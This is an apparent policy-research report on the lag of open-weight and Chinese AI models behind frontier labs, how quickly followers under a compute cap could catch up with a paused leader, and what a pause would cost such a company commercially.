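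Since K3, Epoch AI has published estimates of the lag in individual skills. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model at cyberattack and defense, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organizations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened again in the autumn, but they do make it hard to argue that K3 ended the lag.

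### The US–China gap

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 through the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This is more than twice the lag of open models behind closed ones over roughly the same years. One reason for the difference is that until about 2025, as Lambert notes, the best open models were almost always Meta's Llama models, which are American.

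CAISI has measured the gap more recently and with some tests that no developer has seen. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025.

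K3's lag of about five months on the ECI would continue this decline. Axios reported that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, and said in its headline that the lead was gone. But K3 was still well short of Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind, with six as his median guess, and added that the months "are denser now." Epoch's scores support this last point. Models without reasoning training, which made up the whole frontier before September 2024, improved by 6 points a year, so a five-month lag then meant a gap of 2.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of almost 6. A follower can therefore fall further behind in ability even as its lag in months shrinks.

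### Why the estimates disagree

Evaluators' estimates of GLM-5.2's lag behind the leading models differ by a factor of two. The shortest is from yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and is based on when a closed model first reached the same score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
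| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's scores) | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

*The lag of GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026. The last row counts back to the first frontier model with a higher score.*

Estimates of the gap vary partly because the indexes include different tasks. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, and Chinese developers are strong at both. K3 is only about 1.5 months behind on that index.

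A saturated benchmark, on which most models score close to 100 percent, also makes gaps look small. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview got 99.5. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 41.7 and Mythos Preview got 80.1.

CAISI keeps PortBench private, and followers tend to do worse on private tests. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI had committed to its overall suite before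 it saw DeepSeek's results, which counters the suspicion that an American agency picked tests to make a Chinese model look bad.

Private tests do not always show a follower to be far behind, however. On a fully private benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 1,543 points for K3 and 1,574 for Fable 5. If the points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, Fable 5 would win about 54 percent of direct comparisons. K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so long, expensive runs may have partly made up for lower ability.

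Long tasks show a wider gap than short ones, since a model that makes a small mistake at each step rarely reaches the end. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished in one attempt out of ten. In 41 exercises in exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI treats its own results on long attacks as weaker evidence than its short tests, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of cyber skill or persistence.

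K3 outscored Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for their work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

### Models the public has not seen

All these comparisons use release dates, but leading companies have often had a model for months before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, as scaling01 notes, while Fable 5, a public model of about the same ability, came out on June 9. Dating that level of ability from June would put it three and a half months too late.

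Followers also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference between their delay and the leaders' delay distorts the measured gap. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States might account for a month of that difference. The distortion would be larger if American companies held back their best models altogether, as scaling01 suspected they were doing in July because of legal uncertainty. Epoch also lists unreleased models among the reasons its estimate may be too small.

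A company that stopped training would start the pause with the models it had built but not released, so its real lead would be larger than its public one. It could not easily prove this to a worried government without showing an unreleased model to someone.

A lag in months also doesn't measure whether a follower has become dangerous. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind at cyber tasks when Epoch reported that it could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A follower that is still far from the frontier may therefore have the kind of ability a government might fear.

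### Measuring toward a leader that has stopped

The figures so far measure lag, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap. It is the difference in points divided by the leader's past pace. The forward-looking gap is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level, which is the same difference divided by the follower's future pace.

scaling01 estimates it by extending the followers' trends. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, the company would match Mythos Preview on December 23, 2026. That is 8.6 months after Mythos Preview was announced, but only a little over five months after K3. Forecasters quoted by Sentinel were more cautious, and gave a 73 percent chance that some Chinese model would reach 160 points, roughly Fable 5's level, by March 2027.

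Because both predictions extrapolate from current trends, they include whatever Chinese companies learn from American models that are still improving. None of the measurements separates this learning from the followers' own research, so they don't show how fast followers would close the gap if the leader paused.

Epoch's scores come closest to showing a stalled leader in the year after GPT-4's release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a score of 126.2, and by the end of February 2024 the best public model had reached only 126.5. Open-weight models started far behind, with Meta's LLaMA-65B at 109.7. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was the first to match GPT-4, in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. The first Chinese model to match it in Epoch's table, Qwen2.5-72B, came 18 months after GPT-4.

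During this pause in results, the leaders continued their research and were already working on the reasoning models that reopened the gap in September 2024. GPT-4 also stayed on sale, so followers could study it, as they could study a paused company's last model. The scores from that time are imprecise. GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and if its true score was at the lower end, open models had caught up by April 2024. The followers of 2023 also started much further behind, with more than 16 points to close, about three times the gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

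## Studies of how far developers can advance under a compute cap

The followers that caught up with GPT-4 could train on as much compute as they could buy. Under a compute cap, followers could catch up only through better methods and data, so how long a halted leader stayed ahead would depend mostly on how fast those improved.

Effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency, puts numbers on this. Suppose a leader stops after training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and a cap limits its followers to 10²⁶. Everyone has the same methods at the start, so a follower training at the cap has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the follower can match the leader's old model after t years, where

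t = log 10 / log g

Closing a tenfold gap takes 2.1 years at threefold annual growth, 1.0 year at tenfold growth and 5.7 years at 1.5-fold growth. Each further factor of ten adds the same time again, so followers under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, who face a thousandfold gap, would need 6.3 years at threefold growth.

Without a cap, followers could add chips as well. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A follower that matched that growth while tripling its efficiency each year would increase its effective compute 15-fold a year and catch up in about ten months. In this example, the cap therefore delays the follower by more than a year. The delay is shorter if followers could not have obtained the chips anyway. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia,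 at 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The assumption of equal methods is also doubtful. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers of smaller models are up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. If secret methods made the leader three times as efficient as its followers, the followers would start 30-fold behind and need 3.1 years to catch up at threefold growth a year. However, the same study attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute, which leaves less room for secret methods to explain them.

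### How researchers estimate the growth of efficiency

Researchers infer the efficiency of methods from models that companies have already trained, because they can't observe it directly. For each model they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute, which companies often keep secret. One approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast that minimum falls. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time.

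In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) statistically analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Much of the literature on compute caps still uses their figure.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho, the study's first author, collected them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The main estimates for pretraining run from threefold to 16-fold a year, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess, which also counts the later stages of training, is now tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. In the example, that interval gives a time between seven months and 3.3 years.

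Estimates from record-low compute often depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Ho's statistical model has a different flaw, because it assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the model can't separate the effects of the two. The researcher Parker Whitfill raised this objection, which Ho calls potentially devastating.

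Simpler comparisons still support growth of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies twofold to fivefold growth. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. That period is the closest thing so far to a test of a compute cap, and it suggests that progress would continue under one.

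The highest estimate comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a 2025 post by Aaron Scher. Scher distinguishes the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls from the rate at which better methods advance the frontier. The catch-up rate is the relevant one in the example, because the follower is trying to match a model that already exists. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found that the compute needed fell 16-fold or nearly 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged across capability levels. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Taking other research into account, he estimates a 20-fold yearly reduction, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models and found that Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of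 the compute.

In the comments on Scher's post, a critic replied that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and that reasoning models save on training costs by costing more to use. Both would make catch-up look faster than it is. Catch-up would probably also be slower than Scher's rate during a pause. The frontier kept moving during those years, so a developer trying to match GPT-4 cheaply in 2025 could learn from much better models. If the leader halted, its followers would have no better model to learn from than the one they were trying to match.

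### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

Some innovations save the same share of compute in every training run. Others save more as the run gets larger. Suppose an old method's error falls with compute C as a·C^(−α), and a new method's error as b·C^(−β), leaving aside the error that no model can avoid. The new method then needs only C / f(C) to do what the old one does with C, where

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

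If α and β are equal, the saving f is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with compute.

Ho and colleagues left changes in these exponents out of their main model because the effect looked negligible in their data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect experimentally and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained small language models of up to 29 million parameters and removed innovations one at a time to measure how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and combining them saved much less than the product of their separate gains.

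They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes that help mainly in large training runs: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

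Part of the measured progress therefore required no new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that differ only in compute. All use mixture of experts, a method that runs only part of the model at a time. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but they are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout, with no growth. Followers would stop making this kind of gain as soon as they reached the cap. Methods that the leader had already used would not narrow the gap either. To catch up, followers would need new methods whose combined saving over the leader's, f(10²⁷), was 10.

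A developer capped at 10²⁶ FLOP is not small, however. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware brought over the same time, but the cap in the example is ten billion times higher. Followers working at that cap could use most new large-scale methods. The result also calls for caution because the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating at least 10,000-fold. The figures also leave out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data.

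*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, rather than the usual A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only while A is smaller than T, so a developer whose T was fixed by law would stop improving once A reached T, possibly before catching up with the leader. The paper also offers an explanation of the historical pattern that is more favorable to followers: researchers may have developed large-scale methods because compute was growing. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at that level of compute, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

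*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a later post from Gundlach's team, most closely matches the situation of a capped developer. It estimates progress of around 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is even more skeptical. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have produced perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. A follower that relied on such changes alone would need seven or eight years to close the gap.

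Neither figure includes better data, which Ho thinks may account for most recent progress. Companies now filter web text heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. One data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain tenfold growth in efficiency a year, since that would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. A limit on FLOP would not stop a follower from improving its data, but the best synthetic data comes from strong models, and the leader would have the strongest ones.

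| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Years to make up a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Methods only, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 |
| 2.1-fold | Pretraining methods, reconstructed from experiments | 3.1 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining from 2012 to 2023, statistical model | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, best guess in 2026 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | Catch-up, including distillation | 0.8 |

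*Time that a follower capped at 10²⁶ FLOP would need to match a leader that stopped at 10²⁷.*

The lowest estimate is probably too low, because a real follower could improve its data. The two highest come from years when developers had growing compute or stronger models to learn from, and a cap combined with a halt would remove both. Growth of twofold to fourfold a year seems a reasonable guess. At that rate the leader would stay ahead for 1.7 to 3.3 years, but the evidence doesn't rule out a lead of only one year.

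### Why falling prices are a different measure

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. It tracks the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

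With 13-fold growth a year, the tenfold gap would close in eleven months under the formula. But the 13-fold figure describes the price of using a model, and the formula requires a figure for the compute needed to train one. Prices also fall because chips improve and sellers compete. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until rivals arrive. A company can also spend heavily on training a small model that is cheap to run, for example by distilling a larger one. Its customers then pay less, even though no follower has found a way to reach that level from scratch with less compute.

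An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), tried to separate these causes. It found that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year, according to the figures Scher quotes. After it restricted the comparison to open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divided out cheaper hardware, the remaining fall was about threefold a year. That figure still measures efficiency in running models, and its closeness to the 2024 estimate for training may be a coincidence.

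### How much compute new methods need

A cap could also slow followers by depriving researchers of the compute they need to discover better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used in all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under limits of various sizes.

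| Limit on total FLOP | Innovations within the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| 10²¹ | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| 10²² | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| 10²³ | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| 10²⁴ | 36 of 36 | 100% |

*Counted from the list in the study's appendix. The limit applies to all the experiments reported for one innovation.*

The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The item that used the most compute, a technique for training models to predict several words at once, took 3.85 × 10²³. Even the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed every innovation on the list. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for testing, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100 chips, but a cap on training FLOP would not restrict that testing. A limit on hardware would have to be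 very tight to matter, since researchers could still have made about half of the discoveries with only eight H100s.

These counts omit failed experiments, follow-up work that tested an idea at larger scale, and everything that closed labs kept to themselves. They also give each innovation equal weight, although two of them account for most of the gain in Gundlach's reconstruction. Barnett points out that the counts also err in the other direction, because researchers with little compute would use it more carefully.

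Testing at scale is the more serious constraint. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 and said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that helps only in large runs may look unpromising in small ones, so developers under a cap could miss it. But a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves plenty of room for tests. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that the median, among innovations that need significant compute, will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would not reach 10²⁶ until about 2033. A cap on single training runs also does not limit the number of experiments. At the levels most proposals consider, a cap would therefore do little to stop followers from finding new methods, and would mainly limit what they could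 build.

### Three routes after the leader stops

These rates all describe the field as a whole, and much of its progress has come from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from April 2026, considers what labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can do through their own discoveries, replication and distillation. It assumes that the leaders keep advancing, so the effect of a pause on each of these three methods has to be worked out separately.

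Followers would still make discoveries of their own, as DeepSeek did when it invented a more efficient form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another) and a widely known algorithm for reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI expects labs with little compute to innovate more slowly than labs with plenty of it. Experiments take up most of the leading labs' compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. If followers produced only half of the field's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, threefold growth would drop to 1.7-fold once they had to rely on their own discoveries, and the 2.1 years in the example would become 4.2.

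Replication would end more gradually, because followers could keep working out the leader's existing methods after it stopped, until none were left. Past cases suggest that this takes months. A small team of academics came fairly close to Google DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, scoring 80 on a measure where the original scored 90, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A copied method also needs a new training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, but during a pause the follower would no longer lose ground while it waited. If the leader's scientists kept improving methods in smaller experiments during the pause, some of what they learned would leak, so followers would run out of ideas to copy only if the leader's research stopped too.

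Followers could keep distilling the leader's last model (training their own models on its outputs) for as long as they could use it. Distillation takes little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to distill its R1 reasoning model into smaller ones, and Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy, but Epoch's weak guess is that it makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller without closing it.

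Distillation cannot take a follower past the model it distills. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, the best of the smaller models scored 72.6 percent and the smallest 28.9 percent. Ho, writing about effective compute, also says that distillation lets a developer reach existing capabilities with less compute, but not higher ones. The leader could also limit distillation by restricting access to its model, unless it had already released the weights.

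Suppose distillation gives the follower a one-time threefold saving, which reduces a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold. If its methods then improve threefold a year, the follower closes the gap in 1.1 years instead of 2.1. Scher's 20-fold rate already includes the effects of distillation, so adding this saving to it would count them twice. A follower that had distilled the previous model before the halt would also have less left to gain. The formal models of diffusion cover how replication and distillation weaken as the gap closes.

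### Computation that a training cap may miss

Capability no longer depends only on pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warns that laws written around large pretraining runs could miss newer sources of progress. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Reasoning models trained this way also spend more computation on each answer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Caputo argues that this cutoff may not capture the source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators stretch the phrase "cumulative compute used for [models'] training" quite far.

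These gains are large enough to change the outcome of the example. One estimate in Ho's survey equates the move to reasoning with roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at least on some mathematics and science tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A follower that found another gain of this size outside the cap would catch up at once. Adopting reasoning would not be enough, because the leader has it too. The follower would have to use more reinforcement learning than the leader had, or use it better.

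Treaty drafters can close part of this gap by counting the compute used in every stage of training. They would also need to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, because the usual estimates of training compute cover only the model trained on the data, not the larger model that generated it. Compute used to run models is harder to limit, because companies can still sell their existing models during a pause and need chips to run them.

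This last loophole matters more for security than for sales. A company whose model needed ten times the computation per answer would struggle to serve millions of customers at the leader's price, but a government could easily afford to use such a model to break into a few important networks. Scher cites research in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 per attack, so even a large multiple of that cost would deter few states.

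### Research carried out by AI

AI systems that do research could speed up progress. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research skill, experimental taste, which they define as the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They gave each model eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The model chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them and reported back, so that programming skill would not affect the result. By their measure, a researcher has twice the taste of another if they reach the same score with half the experimental compute.

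Taste in this sense multiplies the value of experimental compute, so AI with better taste would let a capped developer learn more from the same experiments. If that doubled the pace of progress in methods, yearly growth would rise from threefold to ninefold, and the follower in the example would catch up in just over a year instead of 2.1 years.

Better experimental taste might not be enough to achieve that. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models fixed problems, whereas real researchers also have to decide what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well AI agents make that choice by comparing more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general direction than at turning it into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued.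 Matching human choices is an imperfect standard, since humans may have missed good ideas, but the result shows that skill at running experiments is only part of research. In October 2026 Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research and development.

Even a developer that fully automated its research would still be limited by the cap. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that progress could be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine the results. If the largest gains require large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, capped developers could make many discoveries they could not use. Ho leans toward thinking that limited compute would prevent runaway progress, but he considers the evidence shaky and notes that better data might get around the limit.

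The benefit would also be uneven. Anthropic's ban on companies with majority Chinese ownership would keep Chinese followers from using its models for research, and they might have to rely on weaker ones of their own. A halted leader could use its best model to develop methods for use after the pause. But as the gap closes, a follower learns less from the leader, while its own models would improve and give it more help, so the last part of the gap might close faster than the first.

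## Market evidence on what a paused company would lose

When a follower catches up, the leader loses money through commoditization, because it can no longer charge a premium for any task that a free or cheap model does as well. The premium depends on the gap between the two models, not on the leader's absolute capability. Suppose a right answer to some task is worth $10 to a customer and a wrong answer is worth nothing. The leader's model is right 95 percent of the time, while the follower's is right 80 percent of the time and costs 50 cents per attempt. The leader's model is worth $1.50 more per attempt, so the leader can charge up to $2. If the follower reaches 95 percent, the leader can charge only 50 cents, even though its own model is as good as before. If the leader then improved to 99 percent, it could still charge only 90 cents.

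The gap is widest on tasks that only the leader's model can do. If that model succeeded at a new $10 task half the time and no follower's model could do it at all, the leader could charge up to $5 per attempt. Lambert similarly describes a market in which costs collapse once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A paused company would stop adding new tasks while followers caught up on the ones its model could already do.

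### Prices and usage

Anthropic's prices give an idea of what customers will pay for extra capability. *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra, reports that in the fall of 2026 Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells for faster and simpler work.

Open-weight models undercut the leaders' prices by very different amounts. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) compared July prices for a mix of nine input tokens to every output token. The median open-weight frontier model cost about 15 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90 percent less. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's chief technology officer gave an even larger saving of up to 50-fold on routine tasks. The largest discounts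 are on work that many models can already do.

Many buyers have still stayed with the more expensive models. A 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, summarized by MIT Sloan, looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Closed models processed nearly 80 percent of the tokens, although open models reached about 90 percent of the closed models' performance at release and cost 87 percent less to run. Some customers paid for a closed model when an open one was better and cheaper. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving this demand to the better open models would have saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. They suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or poor information kept customers where they were, but do not determine which mattered most.

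By mid-2026 the shares on OpenRouter had nearly reversed. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models processed 69.1 percent of the tokens. The week Kimi K3 was released in July, Axios found that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places.

Open models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens, however, because they charge less per token. If they were 87 percent cheaper at both dates, their share of spending would have risen from about 3 percent to about 23 percent, leaving closed models with more than three-quarters. A leader can also win back volume by cutting prices. After OpenAI did so, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter in mid-August, according to Sacra, while Anthropic's more expensive Opus 5 ranked ninth.

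OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they are a poor guide to large companies, where the evidence is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that after the companies invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive." But *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Open models gained market share, but the market grew so fast that the leaders' sales also rose sharply.

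### After R1 and K3

The release of a strong open-weight model is the closest thing to an experiment on how catch-up affects leaders. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value. Four days after that, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model for the first time, though it had announced the model in December.

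The shock faded quickly, and Nvidia's shares passed their old peak by the summer. Those shares were an indirect measure of AI developers' losses, because investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. Anthropic's sales show no damage, with revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.38 billion in the third quarter alone.

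The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the fear that rivals would catch up. O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own "DeepSeek moment"*, reported that the model was billed as just as good at half the price. The day after the release, Gordon (2026) also compared it to DeepSeek in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*.

Anthropic's accounts for July to September cover the first weeks in which customers could choose K3. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion, up 47 percent from the previous quarter, after growth of 144 percent the quarter before. Price reductions and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million. At the same usage, revenue would have been 3.5 percent higher without them. Price pressure therefore reduced revenue, but by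 much less than growth in usage increased it.

K3 may have had little to do with the slower growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models fell behind its rivals' in practical quality for a time. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. If his explanation is right, falling behind a rival affects a leader's growth within one quarter. The rival that mattered here was OpenAI, another American leader, which an agreement between the two companies could have restrained.

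Investors were still willing to buy shares in a frontier developer four months after K3. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed the day 17 percent above the offer price while US indexes were at seven-month lows. But those investors were buying a company that expected to keep advancing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

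A modest loss of pricing power could greatly reduce Anthropic's valuation. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was about 44 percent in the second quarter. The $965 billion valuation of May 2026 depended on a margin of 40 to 50 percent, along with revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. PitchBook estimated that a margin below 35 percent would reduce the company's fair value by 70 to 81 percent. If usage and costs stayed the same, a 14 percent price cut would lower the margin from 44 to 35 percent. Better hardware or fuller use of it could lower serving costs enough to offset a price cut, as PitchBook (2026) notes in a later analysis.

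### The accounts of a paused company

No leading company has stopped training for longer than a few weeks, so all these figures come from companies that were still advancing. They can illustrate the effect of a long pause but not measure it.

A hypothetical company about the size of Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, with the quarterly figures multiplied by four and rounded, has revenue of $70 billion a year. It spends $40 billion on compute and $23 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $7 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went on serving customers. The hypothetical company therefore spends $12 billion of its compute budget on serving customers and $28 billion on research and training.

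In a hypothetical case, half of a paused company's revenue is a premium over what followers charge, and that premium shrinks steadily to zero over the year followers need to catch up. Usage stays constant, and the company keeps its customers by matching the followers' prices. It stops all research and training but still pays for its other staff and offices.

| | Before the pause | First year | Second year |
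|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 70 | 52.5 | 35 |
| Profit if it can cancel all research compute | 7 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Profit if it must still pay 70% of its whole compute bill | 7 | 1.5 | −16 |
| Profit if it can cancel nothing | 7 | −10.5 | −28 |
| Profit in a universal freeze, all research compute canceled | 7 | 35 | 35 |
| Profit in a universal freeze, nothing canceled | 7 | 7 | 7 |

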